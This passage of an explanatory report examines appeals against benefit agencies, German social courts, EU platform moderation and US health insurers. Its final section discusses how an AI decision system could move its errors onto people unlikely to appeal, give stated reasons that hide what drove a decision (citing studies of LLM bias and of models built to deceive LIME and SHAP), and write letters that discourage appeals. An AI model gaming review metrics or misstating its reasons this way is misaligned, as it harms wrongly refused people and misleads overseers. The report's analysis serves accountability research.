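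People can start a lawsuit without waiting for a decision, but they can appeal only after a first decision has gone against them, which limits the number of appeals. The hypothetical agency that refuses 10,000 claims cannot receive more than 10,000 first-level appeals, however easy appealing becomes. But at an agency where people now appeal 4 per cent of refusals, appeals could still multiply by 25 before reaching that limit.

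### Eighty-four suspected floods

To find out whether the same thing is happening in public services more widely, Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax and the courts. An LLM with web search suggested 2,288 services that might be affected, and a person discarded 78. An LLM then researched each remaining service and a second LLM call reviewed the findings, for up to five rounds. Finally, a person decided whether each case belonged in the dataset.

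A case had to meet three conditions: AI could plausibly make submissions easier, there was evidence that demand had changed to match, and an official or a reputable outside source had said that AI was involved. Eighty-four cases, fewer than one in twenty, met all three. The third condition eliminated the most candidates.

In 42 of the 84 cases, submissions had become both more numerous and longer or more complex. In another 34 they were only longer or more complex, and in 8 only more numerous. Increased length or complexity therefore looks more common than increased numbers. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that the method may exaggerate this difference, because officials can recognise AI prose when they read it. A short form filled in with AI looks like any other, so officials may attribute a rise in such forms to something else.

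The dataset is better evidence that many officials see a problem than of how large the problem is. Officials blamed AI in 58 cases, and they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction across so many countries and services. But only 25 cases include figures over several years, and some of those increases began before ChatGPT. The search also recorded only suspected floods, so it can't be used to estimate what share of public services have one.

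Hardly any of the suspected floods of AI-written filings are attacks, and most of the people involved seem to be ordinary users acting in good faith. Some individuals do cheat, such as applicants in Brazil who tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. A few organised campaigns have sent freedom of information requests in bulk or challenged large numbers of voter registrations. If an agency treats every surge as an attack, its defences will therefore mostly affect the people it is supposed to serve.

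Two of the more serious cases involve appeals, namely objections to Dutch municipalities' property valuations and lawsuits in the German social courts. The Dutch objections are much like the council tax challenge that Loosemore's agent prepared for 12p. Schmitz and colleagues identify two features that the serious cases share. First, a successful submission is worth real money, or the law requires someone to deal with every submission. Second, the difficulty of filing used to keep the numbers down, because the rules themselves set few limits.

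Schmitz and colleagues think it unlikely that agencies will stop functioning. The strain so far is moderate, and fees and limits on access have stopped earlier surges, such as mass comment campaigns. In 14 of the 84 cases, governments had already made submission harder. This is less reassuring for appellants, because an agency can cope with a surge by turning away people with good cases.

### The German social courts

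Germany has come closest so far to a mass of AI-assisted appeals against welfare decisions. A local office called a Jobcenter decides claims for basic income support. If it refuses or cuts the benefit, the claimant can file an objection, and the Jobcenter must review its decision. If that fails, the claimant can sue in a social court. Claimants don't need a lawyer there and seldom pay anything, although there are now plans for a fee.

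An ordinary suit at the social court in Duisburg took 13.65 months on average in 2025, according to the court's *Pressebericht 2025*. Someone who cannot pay this month's rent can therefore also ask the court for an emergency order, which comes much sooner. Most of the alarm about AI-written filings concerns these emergency applications.

The figures in circulation cover different periods and kinds of case, and are easy to confuse. Walsroder Zeitung's *Eilverfahren um 47 Prozent gestiegen* reports a survey for 2025 by a German judges' magazine. Sell's *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (2026) reproduces national figures for the first seven months of 2026 from two claimants' organisations, Tacheles and Sanktionsfrei, and a lawyers' association, the RAV. These cover only disputes with Jobcenters.

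| Period | Type of case | Change on a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Ordinary suits in social courts | +10% | Walsroder Zeitung |
| 2025 | Emergency proceedings in social courts | +47% | Walsroder Zeitung |
| 2025 | Caseload at some social courts | +55% | Schmitz and colleagues |
| January–July 2026 | Objections to Jobcenter decisions | +31% | Sell |
| January–July 2026 | Ordinary suits against Jobcenters | about +19% | Sell |
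| January–July 2026 | Emergency proceedings against Jobcenters | +125% | Sell |

The 55 per cent figure comes from particular courts, so it can be much higher than the survey's 10 per cent for ordinary suits. The 125 per cent increase was nationwide, with emergency proceedings rising in all 16 German states and more than doubling in 12. *Streit ums Bürgergeld* (Piekarz, 2026) notes that there were more of these proceedings in the first seven months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

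Judges mostly blame AI for the added workload. The Walsroder Zeitung reports that social courts in Hanover, Kiel, Dresden, Leipzig and Schleswig told a German news network they were receiving more AI-written documents from claimants. Applications often run to 20 pages or more. Emergency applications take priority, which leaves judges less time for ordinary suits, so people who filed those suits may wait longer. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Sozialgericht Aurich* describes filings at another court that are often long but have little substance.

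The strongest warning came from Christine Fuchsloch, president of the Federal Social Court, Germany's highest court for social law. She said in an interview with Rath (2026), *KI-erzeugte Schriftsätze, die zu nichts führen* ("AI-generated filings that lead nowhere"), that the AI-driven rise in emergency proceedings could block the courts. However, n-tv's *KI macht Sozialgerichten zu schaffen* (2026) lists AI as one of several reasons for the flood of suits in Bavaria.

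Another possible reason is a lack of lawyers. Germany has about 1,600 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with more than 11,000 in employment law, and Sell writes that the number in social law has been falling for years. A claimant who cannot find a lawyer may use a chatbot instead.

### Are the Jobcenters to blame?

The groups behind the 2026 figures instead believe people are going to court because Jobcenters are making harsher decisions and leaving them without money for essentials. Helena Steinhaus of Sanktionsfrei says the organisation now routinely makes payments to keep people from becoming homeless.

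The groups also point out how often claimants win. In 2025, between a quarter and a third of completed objections led to a full or partial correction, as did about a third of completed suits. People filed about half a million objections that year. If Jobcenters completed roughly as many, they changed between about 125,000 and 170,000 of their own decisions. About half of the successful objections succeeded because of a mistake or omission by the administration. These figures don't support the view that most decisions are sound and chatbots are causing needless disputes.

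Stricter rules may have added to the disputes. A new form of basic income support replaced the old one in 2026, and the first court rulings on it are now appearing. *Sozialgerichte stoppen erste Jobcenter-Bescheide zum neuen Grundsicherungsgeld* (Anhalt, 2026) describes a decision that cut a claimant's housing support by €669.50 a month. Courts have suspended some such cuts and let others stand. Anyone who loses that much rent money has good reason to ask for an emergency order, even without AI help.

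The judges could still be right despite these success rates, which cover objections and ordinary suits that ended in 2025. The judges are complaining chiefly about emergency applications in 2026, and the extra applications could be much weaker than the old ones without affecting the 2025 figures. But the judges have published no count of AI-written filings to support their account, and the Walsroder Zeitung notes that courts do not record which filings are AI-written.

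The federal government has no count either. Bundesregierung's *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2026) answers a parliamentary question that cited the Federal Social Court's complaints and asked whether AI-written filings were also increasing in other branches of the courts. The government replied on 18 May that it knew people used AI to write court documents but had no systematic surveys or reliable figures showing a recent increase. This reply is sometimes useful to people who doubt the judges, but it settles very little, because the government had not measured the trend and answered before the figures for January to July existed.

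Emergency applications rose far more than ordinary suits, which fits both explanations. Jobcenters may have been stopping people's rent payments, and those people cannot wait a year for a ruling. Or claimants may have been learning from chatbots about an emergency procedure they had never heard of, then using the chatbots to write their applications. The rise in every state does not help to decide between the two explanations, since chatbots and national benefit rules both reach every state.

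Emergency proceedings had already risen by 47 per cent in 2025, before the new benefit began, so the new rules cannot explain the whole increase. The 31 per cent rise in objections is weak evidence for a cause other than LLMs, because an objection can be a short letter with no legal argument, and an LLM saves less work in writing one. Jobcenters may simply be making more decisions that people want to fight.

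The number of adverse decisions would help to test this. If Jobcenters refused or cut benefits 31 per cent more often in early 2026 than a year before, the appeal rate at the first stage did not change, and there was no rise in people's willingness to object that AI could have caused. If the number of adverse decisions stayed level, people became much more willing to challenge them. The caseload figures alone are consistent with either. Emergency proceedings in areas the new rules do not cover, such as disputes over wheelchairs, would be another check, because stricter rules on basic income support could not cause an increase there.

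The share of emergency applications that succeed also matters, but a fall in it would be easy to misread. Suppose a court received 100 applications last year and granted 30. This year it receives 225, in line with the national increase, and grants 36. The share granted has fallen by almost half, to 16 per cent, but the court has helped six more people. It has also rejected 189 applications instead of 70. Most of the new applications would then be failing, as the judges say, while more people would be getting help they were entitled to, as the welfare groups say.

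## What do the appeal records of platforms and insurers show?

Far more people appeal to online platforms than to courts. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, or nearly 50 million. These decisions include deleting posts, suspending accounts and "shadow banning" users, which means showing their posts to fewer people without telling them. In nearly every case, the company that applied the rule and ruled on any complaint had also written the rule. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99 per cent of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms and conditions, not to remove content reported as illegal.

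Until recently, each platform reported these figures in its own format. The EU introduced a standard template in July 2025, and the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists two rounds of reports using it, the first from February 2026 and the second from August. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the February round, which covers the second half of 2025. The largest platforms disclosed the outcomes of 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39 per cent of them.

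| Service, July–December 2025 | Complaints | Reversed, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | not disclosed |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram together | 15.3 million | about 36% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 510,000 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 430,000 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 130,000 | 11.8% |

The marketplaces have the highest reversal rates. A likely reason is that they take down listings on little evidence and wait for the seller to send paperwork, so nobody examines the product properly until the seller complains. YouTube's rate may be low because its first decisions are unusually accurate, because its users often complain without good grounds, or because its reviewers are reluctant to disagree with the original decision. The overturn rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.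 Google Search received more complaints than any other service and published no outcomes for them.

These comparisons are rough because platforms assess their own performance and do not all count a "complaint" the same way. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), published before the first standardised reports, warns that Meta could not always separate Facebook's figures from those of its other services. The standardised reporting template has not resolved these problems. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* records that on 2 December 2026 officials and platforms were still discussing data quality and inconsistencies in how platforms report.

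### How few decisions anyone contests

The 45 million complaints are few compared with the decisions platforms made. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025, according to the trade publication Global Dating Insights. If every complaint to TikTok had concerned one of those removals, users would have contested 14 per cent of them. The real share is probably lower, because users also complain about suspended accounts and about posts that TikTok declined to take down.

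TikTok's software handled 93.8 per cent of the violating content without human review, and later checks confirmed 97.6 per cent of those automated decisions as correct. On those figures, the software made about 2.5 million mistaken removals, yet TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. Both figures could be right, because the reversals cover more kinds of decision and include partial ones. TikTok may also give users the benefit of the doubt when they complain but not when it checks accuracy. Still, it is odd that complaints from a minority of users led to almost three times as many reversals as the estimated number of mistakes.

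Platforms also stop people from complaining. The Act's rule against users who frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints led to 1.65 million suspensions in those six months, of which YouTube imposed 1.52 million. Platforms suspended only 438 users for unfounded reports about other people's content. If each of YouTube's suspensions followed three unfounded complaints, they would make up about 65 per cent of the 7.0 million complaints it decided. That is possible if spammers appeal every removal. Otherwise, YouTube is suspending people after very few complaints, or counting suspensions in a way that isn't clear from its figures.

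Few users go further, taking only 14,989 disputes to out-of-court bodies in the same half-year, roughly one for every 1,800 complaints that a platform had turned down. Those bodies decided 7,770 disputes and ruled against the platform in 85.5 per cent. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may survive to this stage, or that platforms may be too lenient when they review their own decisions. The dispute bodies' own records strongly support a third explanation, that in most of these cases the platform never sent the material the body needed to review.

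### Winning by default

Appeals Centre Europe is one of the busiest of these bodies. A user fills in a free online form, and staff check whether the dispute falls within the Centre's remit. They then ask the platform for the post or, if the user was suspended, the last post that led to the suspension. If the platform sends it, reviewers decide whether the platform followed its own rules, interpreting those rules with human rights in mind. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre may rule for the user on that ground, which is called a default decision.

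Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers the year to March 2026. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, found about 12,400 eligible and made nearly 10,300 decisions, taking an average of 65 days for each. After reviewing the content, it upheld the platform's decision in 1,193 cases and overturned it in 1,714. The other 7,378 decisions, 72 per cent of the total, went to the user by default, without a reviewer seeing the content. Users therefore won 88 per cent of all decisions but only 59 per cent of those that were reviewed.

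User Rights, a Berlin body that does the same work, has a similar record. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of concluded proceedings, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. But where a platform had restricted content and should have supplied it for review, User Rights based 66 per cent of its decisions on missing information, and nearly all of those went to the user. Staff of User Rights and of Tremau, a company that sells moderation software, wrote the article, and both organisations have an interest in a larger and better-connected system. Their figures still count against citing the 85.5 per cent as proof that platforms usually get it wrong.

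A default rule is meant to stop platforms from ending disputes by ignoring them. In court, a defendant who fails to appear can lose and then face enforcement. Under Article 21, a platform can lose by default, but it doesn't have to obey the ruling. The ruling also contains no finding about the post or the account, so a platform that did want to reconsider would learn nothing from it. A user can be told they have won and still be unable to log in, and the Centre hears from frustrated users in this position every week.

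Suspended accounts fare worst. People sent the Centre more than 14,000 requests about them, and more than 5,000 were eligible.

| What the dispute was about | Default decisions | Decisions after review | Platform overturned, of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | roughly 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed content | about 1,200 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left online | about 1,100 | more than 2,100 | 63% |

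The pattern depends on who holds the evidence. When a platform leaves a post up, the Centre can usually still see it through the link the user supplied. When a platform removes a post, the Centre depends on the platform to produce it. Suspended users can't even open their accounts to find out which post led to the suspension. Suspensions therefore get the least review, although they are the most severe penalty, and users may lose their photographs, their contacts and sometimes their income.

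A default also does not show that the suspension was wrong. If the 35 per cent rate held for all the suspensions that nobody could examine, about 1,750 of those users would have deserved their accounts back and about 3,250 would not, but the Centre gave all of them the same ruling. The true split could be quite different, because the 35 per cent comes from the few files that platforms supplied, and those may not be typical.

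### Why platforms do not send the file

Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram suspensions. Platforms sometimes reply that they cannot locate the content. Appeals Centre Europe rejects this excuse when the user has given every detail that the platform agreed was enough to identify the post. Sometimes a platform sends something else, such as the user's profile biography, which is little use for judging a post. Some platforms have also argued that Article 21 does not cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules, which the Centre considers wrong. The Centre is also concerned about YouTube's position that comments fall outside the Act.

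Some companies do face practical difficulties. Eder and colleagues explain that a platform may keep its moderation records in several unconnected systems, which makes it hard to assemble the history of one account. The Austrian dispute body reported that a complicated process for connecting platforms had hindered cooperation in about 44 per cent of its admissible cases. Hungary's body had a dedicated submission system with the platform that dominates its caseload, but the system had technical faults throughout 2025. These problems explain short delays better than delays of years. A company that can suspend an account for a particular post must have been able to identify the post at the time.

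Sharing users' data with an outside body also needs a legal arrangement, and YouTube took a long time to reach one. By the end of August 2025, it had sent the Centre nothing, and the Centre had decided only 29 of more than 340 eligible YouTube disputes, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. YouTube and the Centre completed a data-sharing agreement after the Centre published those figures in October, and YouTube then sent its first posts for review.

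Users also contribute to the problem by filing ineligible complaints. User Rights declared 4,281 of its 8,749 cases inadmissible, about half of those because the dispute lay outside Article 21. Hungary's body rejects complaints from people who lost their accounts after a hack, because it cannot identify a decision to review. Someone locked out of an account must find it hard to guess in advance whether their complaint qualifies.

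### Whether anyone carries out the decision

User Rights is the best source on this point because it asks platforms what they did after each ruling. On its broader measure, platforms ended up treating the content as User Rights thought they should in 64.9 per cent of cases overall, near 90 per cent at TikTok and around 13 per cent at Meta. The measure is generous because it includes cases where the platform corrected itself early in the proceedings and cases where User Rights agreed with the platform, so no change was needed.

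A narrower measure is how often complainants got what they wanted, such as a restored post or the removal of one they had reported. That happened in 69 per cent of cases at TikTok, 53 per cent at LinkedIn and fewer than 7 per cent at Meta, although the companies work under the same law and before the same body. Differences in the cases could explain some of this gap, but hardly all of it.

Much of the benefit seems to come from early correction. At the start of a case, User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider its decision. Platforms reversed their decisions at this stage in 35.8 per cent of completed cases, but the rate was above half at one platform and about 2 per cent at another. When a platform reverses its decision, the user gets a remedy without waiting for a ruling, and the platform avoids having to defend a decision that it may never have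 looked at closely.

Appeals Centre Europe has less information, because platforms do not consistently tell it what they did after its decisions. It knows of some successful appeals, such as that of a Czech photographer who disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in December 2025. The Centre found that the picture met Meta's rules for adult viewers, and Meta restored it the following March. Three civil society groups that report hate speech were much less successful. The Centre reviewed the content in more than 1,000 of their disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 68 per cent, but it knows of only a handful of cases in which the platform then acted. In the rest, platforms either rejected the Centre's decision or did not reply.

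Those disputes exposed the kind of recurring error that appeals are meant to reveal. One of the groups, digiQ, reported posts in Slovak attacking Roma, migrants and other minorities. Most had either escaped the platforms' automated filters or were never assessed, and the Centre overturned the platform's decision in 84 per cent of the digiQ cases it reviewed. A platform could infer from this that its filters are weak in Slovak and fix them. However, the Centre rules on one post at a time and leaves general observations out of its decisions, so someone at the platform has to look for the pattern to find it.

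A group that files in bulk can look like an attacker. In March 2026 Vigilia Tech, a non-profit organisation, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram around a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. A volume limit would have restricted Vigilia Tech, even though the Centre overturned Meta in all 20 of the disputes it had reviewed when it published its report. Several of the posts were still online. There were nine times as many eligible disputes that month as in April 2025. The Centre attributes the growth to new services, a new right to contest suspensions and campaigns by such groups, and gives no sign that AI-written filings played a part.

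HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, found in *Rights without reach* (2025) that platforms removed only about half of the illegal content it reported, even after internal complaints and, in many cases, out-of-court proceedings. YouTube removed about a third. HateAid itself judged what was illegal, so platforms might dispute some of the examples, but HateAid is also far better equipped to appeal than most users.

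### What regulators have done

In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Facebook's and Instagram's internal appeals do not let users add explanations or evidence, which makes it hard for them to say why a decision was wrong. A senior EU official quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act* called the complaint mechanisms "too difficult for users to go through to the end". According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, Ireland's regulator had passed dozens of user complaints to the investigation. Meta denies any breach and says it has changed its reporting and appeal tools since the Digital Services Act took effect.

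When an appeal has no room for an explanation, the user presses a button, and a person or system reviews the same post with the same information. That can catch a slip, but not a mistake about context, such as treating a slur as abuse when the user quoted it to condemn it. An LLM wouldn't help this user, because the appeal has nowhere to enter text.

*Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) explains that a final finding of breach can bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, although a platform can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding changes first. Courts have not yet settled whether users can sue a platform for breaking the Act. If they can't, someone whose default decision a platform ignores depends on a regulator choosing to act. Regulators have some material to work with, since platforms must publish the share of out-of-court decisions they carry out, and the Act lists carrying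 them out as one way the largest platforms can reduce risks to society. Regulators, platforms and dispute bodies are also negotiating shared standards for sending content.

Meta's Oversight Board, a separate review body the company set up before the Act, offers a narrower route for appeals. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* says the Board will examine, for the first time, Meta's approach to disabling accounts. The review might improve the rules for everyone, but it will not decide thousands of individual suspensions.

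### Health insurers

In the United States, the Affordable Care Act lets a patient whose insurer refuses treatment on medical grounds appeal to the insurer and then to an independent organisation. That organisation's ruling binds the insurer, whereas Article 21 provides no binding outside review. Few patients come close to reaching the independent review.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed federal data on plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the government's insurance marketplace. In 2023 the insurers refused 19 per cent of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Patients appealed fewer than 1 per cent of those refusals, and insurers reversed 44 per cent of the ones patients appealed. In the survey that the American Hospital Association reported on, about half of the patients who had faced a refusal said they had appealed. The two figures are not directly comparable,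 because the survey asked people about refusals they remembered, while KFF counted every rejected claim, including billing problems that a patient may never have heard about.

Appeals are more common, and succeed more often, in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that the government pays to cover older and disabled people. KFF found that in 2023 these plans decided nearly 50 million requests for prior authorisation, the approval a doctor must get from the insurer before treating a patient. The plans refused 3.2 million requests in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and the plans reversed 81.7 per cent of the refusals appealed. In total, the plans reversed about 306,000 refusals, and nobody appealed 2.8 million.

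A refusal before treatment gives the doctor a reason to appeal, and the doctor often holds the missing records. This may explain much of the difference between the two markets. It also means that an 81.7 per cent overturn rate does not show that plans get four in five refusals wrong. In a random sample of Medicare Advantage prior authorisation refusals from June 2019, the inspector general of the federal health department found that 13 per cent were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules.

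Insurers began using predictive software in these decisions before patients had LLMs. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, while the company was automating its reviews. The timing alone does not prove that automation caused the rise.

In 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company cut off care based on those estimates, that more than 90 per cent of the refusals patients appealed were reversed, and that the company carried on because only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. If the families' figures were right, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals.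 The insurer would keep whatever it had saved on the other 9,982, so even a perfectly fair appeals department would cost it almost nothing.

Patients now have their own software for writing appeals. Fight Health Insurance, a free tool by the software engineer Holden Karau, drafts an appeal from the patient's refusal letter. Claimable sells AI-written appeals and has advertised that roughly 80 per cent succeed. That figure comes from the company itself and has no comparison group, and customers who pay for an appeal may have better cases than average. Medicare Advantage plans already reverse about the same share of appealed refusals. So the advertised rate does not show that an LLM writes a more persuasive letter than a doctor's office does.

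The tools could still do a lot of good without raising the success rate of appeals, by getting more people to file them. If patients with marketplace plans appealed 10 per cent of refusals, their insurers would receive more than ten times as many appeals as in 2023. Even if the success rate fell by half, far more patients would get their treatment paid for. Insurers would also need more reviewers, and insurers that use AI to refuse claims would be tempted to use it to answer the appeals.

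If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its refusal on appeal or misses the deadline for deciding, it must send the case file to an independent reviewer who can overrule it, even if the patient doesn't ask. By contrast, when a social media company doesn't respond, the result is a default decision that the company can ignore. The Medicare rule is useful, but it only helps patients who made the first appeal, and it can't guarantee that the file contains everything that led to the refusal, such as a computer program's estimate of when the patient should go home.

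A binding ruling may not give a patient a lasting remedy. The Center for Medicare Advocacy, a non-profit law organisation, has described nursing home patients who win an appeal against the end of their cover and then, within days, receive another notice ending it. The plan has obeyed the ruling, which covered only the earlier notice. The patient, who is still ill, has to appeal again or start paying for the stay.

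## How could an AI decision system make its own mistakes harder to appeal?

The families suing UnitedHealth say the company relied on how rarely patients appeal. An AI system could come to exploit the same fact without anyone planning it, if the people who build or buy it judge it by how many of its decisions reviewers reverse.

### Moving errors to people who do not appeal

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people in each of two groups. The first group appeals 20 per cent of these refusals, the second appeals 1 per cent, and every appeal succeeds. Reviewers therefore reverse 200 decisions in the first group and 10 in the second. A new version of the agency's software then wrongly refuses 500 fewer people in the first group and 500 more in the second. At the same appeal rates, reversals fall from 210 to 115, but the agency still wrongly refuses 2,000 people.

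| | Wrongful refusals, group that appeals 20% | Wrongful refusals, group that appeals 1% | All wrongful refusals | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 210 |
| 500 errors move to the second group | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 115 |
| Second group's errors eliminated | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 500 fewer errors in the first group, 2,500 more in the second | 500 | 3,500 | 4,000 | 135 |

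Someone who sees only the reversals would think moving the 500 errors is as good as eliminating 475 errors in the first group. Eliminating all 1,000 wrongful refusals in the second group prevents only ten reversals, as many as eliminating 50 in the first group. In the bottom row, reversals fall by more than a third even though the agency wrongly refuses twice as many people as it did with the old version.

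An AI decision system can make its mistakes harder to appeal without anyone intending it. A manager who tries several versions and keeps the one with the fewest decisions reversed on appeal will tend to pick one whose mistakes fall on people who don't appeal. Automated training can have the same effect through thousands of small adjustments. The software doesn't need data on who appeals, because other details can serve as proxies. A claim often reveals someone's schooling, first language or address, and when Social Security offices closed, people with less education were more likely to give up on applying.

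The underlying difficulty is that earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court, so a program that predicts failures to appear has no outcome to learn from in that case. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a closely related problem in medicine, called verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test only to certain patients, the results can misstate how accurate a diagnosis is for everyone else.

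An agency usually learns that a refusal was wrong only if the person appeals and wins. Suppose the agency refuses equal numbers of people in the two groups, and its developers count every refusal that nobody overturned as correct. The second group's refusals will then appear to contain a twentieth as many errors as the first group's, even though the true numbers are equal. Training on those figures teaches the system that refusing people in the second group is rarely a mistake.

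Retraining can make a mistake permanent. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that a lender who retrains only on the outcomes it can see may end up with the model furthest from the right one, out of all the models it could choose. In their example, every applicant would repay, but nine in ten have a trait that the lender's current model counts against them. The lender refuses them, sees the rest repay, and takes this as support for the model. Retraining then makes the trait count against applicants as heavily as the model allows. If the lender had repayment data on all applicants, retraining would have led it to ignore the trait and accept everyone.

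The general problem is therefore well established in theory, but there is no good evidence yet that a deployed system has moved errors towards people who seldom appeal. At least one company has looked into making the predictions this would require. According to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*, by December 2022 UnitedHealthcare had a working group on how machine learning could predict which refusals of post-hospital care would be appealed and overturned. The article does not show that the company went on to use such a model.

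Even a well-meant use of those predictions could cause harm. An insurer might approve the claims it expects to lose on appeal, which would spare those patients a delay. But patients with equally good claims who were unlikely to appeal would still go without care, and the insurer's appeal figures would improve.

A letter to UnitedHealthcare from the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), citing the federal health department's inspector general, says that when people appealed against being refused admission to a skilled nursing facility, the insurer reversed 99.7 per cent of the refusals. It also says that naviHealth, a sister company that manages such requests, refused nursing home residents more than three times as often as other Medicare Advantage members. These figures look suspicious because nursing home residents may well find it harder to appeal than most people.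 However, the letter doesn't give their appeal rate, and people who already live in a nursing home may have a different medical case for admission. The figures are a good reason to re-examine those refusals, but they don't show that software shifted errors onto the residents.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

Appellants usually respond to the reasons in the refusal letter. If something else drove the decision, they can spend the whole appeal on a point that didn't affect it, and a reviewer who checks the stated reason may find that it is true.

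In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that software can produce misleading explanations of a model's decisions. They targeted LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that estimate what drove a decision by feeding a model many altered versions of a case. They built models that discriminated by race in real cases but detected the altered ones and handled those without discriminating, so the tools reported harmless reasons. The deception depended on people deliberately designing the models this way.

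LLMs can give misleading reasons without any such plan. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. An LLM proposed details that might affect a decision, and the researchers produced pairs of applications differing only in one such detail. They looked for details that consistently pushed decisions in one direction but that the model cited as a reason in at most 30 per cent of the pairs where its decision changed.

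Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence described them as belonging to a minority religion. Where that sentence changed the decision, the model cited religion only 12.4 per cent of the time. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one and as acceptable in the other. Someone who received the refusal would naturally dispute the ratio, and the reviewer would find it correct and uphold the decision.

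The hidden effects in hiring were also small, about three to five percentage points, and mostly favoured women and Black candidates. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) cites an experiment by Karvonen and Marks that found gaps of up to 12 points in the same direction once the task included realistic context. It also cites studies in which LLMs favoured white applicants over Hispanic ones or gave Black men lower scores, so it is hard to predict which groups a particular system will disadvantage.

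These results are easy to overstate. About a third of the effects that Arcuschin and colleagues detected have confidence intervals that include zero, and all seven models date from 2025 or earlier. The models also openly cited many of the details that influenced their decisions. Still, an unstated influence of a few percentage points could affect thousands of people in a large benefits programme, and no one could find it by reading a single refusal letter.

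Asking an LLM to write the letter after the decision may make the problem worse. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that LLMs acting as judges tended to favour whichever side a label indicated, even when the label was wrong. An LLM that knows an agency has refused a claim might similarly find reasons for the refusal in any file, although the experiment did not test this.

Unfaithful reasons are harder to show in deployment because an outsider rarely sees both the letter and the system's output. One American case comes close to showing them. In its 2024 report, the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described a naviHealth document from 2019, the year before UnitedHealth bought the firm. The document appeared to project that a patient in a nursing facility would need 16.6 days of care. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further cover on the 17th day. One case could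 be a coincidence, and UnitedHealth disputes that such estimates decide coverage. But if a letter in such a case said only that the patient no longer needed skilled care, the patient would not know there was an estimate to dispute.

### Could a system write letters that discourage appeals?

Most refusals have more than one true explanation, so the decision-maker can choose which one to give. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss a risk that other philosophers have named "explanation hacking". An employer might tell a rejected candidate that a PhD would have secured the job, which could be true even if being white would also have secured it. The candidate is then left thinking about further study instead of discrimination.

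An AI system that writes refusal letters could learn to discourage appeals if its developers reward it for a low appeal rate. It could do this without lying. If people tend to give up after reading one true explanation and to appeal after reading another, training would favour the first. This argument is plausible, but no experiment or documented case supports it yet.

Some critics reply that human officials have always given reasons other than their real ones. Huang and Grote note the objection that it is a double standard to demand more of software than of traditional decision-makers. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) provides some evidence that people and LLMs behave alike here. LLMs said that gender should not influence immigration decisions but slightly favoured women when choosing between applicants, much as people do.

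As critics point out, no official could guarantee that every letter gives the true cause of a decision, so it would be unfair to require that of software alone. But an agency can test its software for bias by running it on thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's religion. It can't run the same test on an official, who can't forget an applicant's religion and decide the case again. The agency also has more reason to test software, because a hidden bias in the program affects everyone who applies.

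### Explanations that give no ground for challenge

An accurate explanation can also be useless for an appeal. Many organisations favour counterfactual explanations, which tell people what difference in their details would have changed the outcome, such as a $5,000 higher income. These are easy to produce and understand, and they reveal little about how the model works. They help someone who accepts the decision and wants to do better next time, but they don't tell an appellant whether the decision was wrong.

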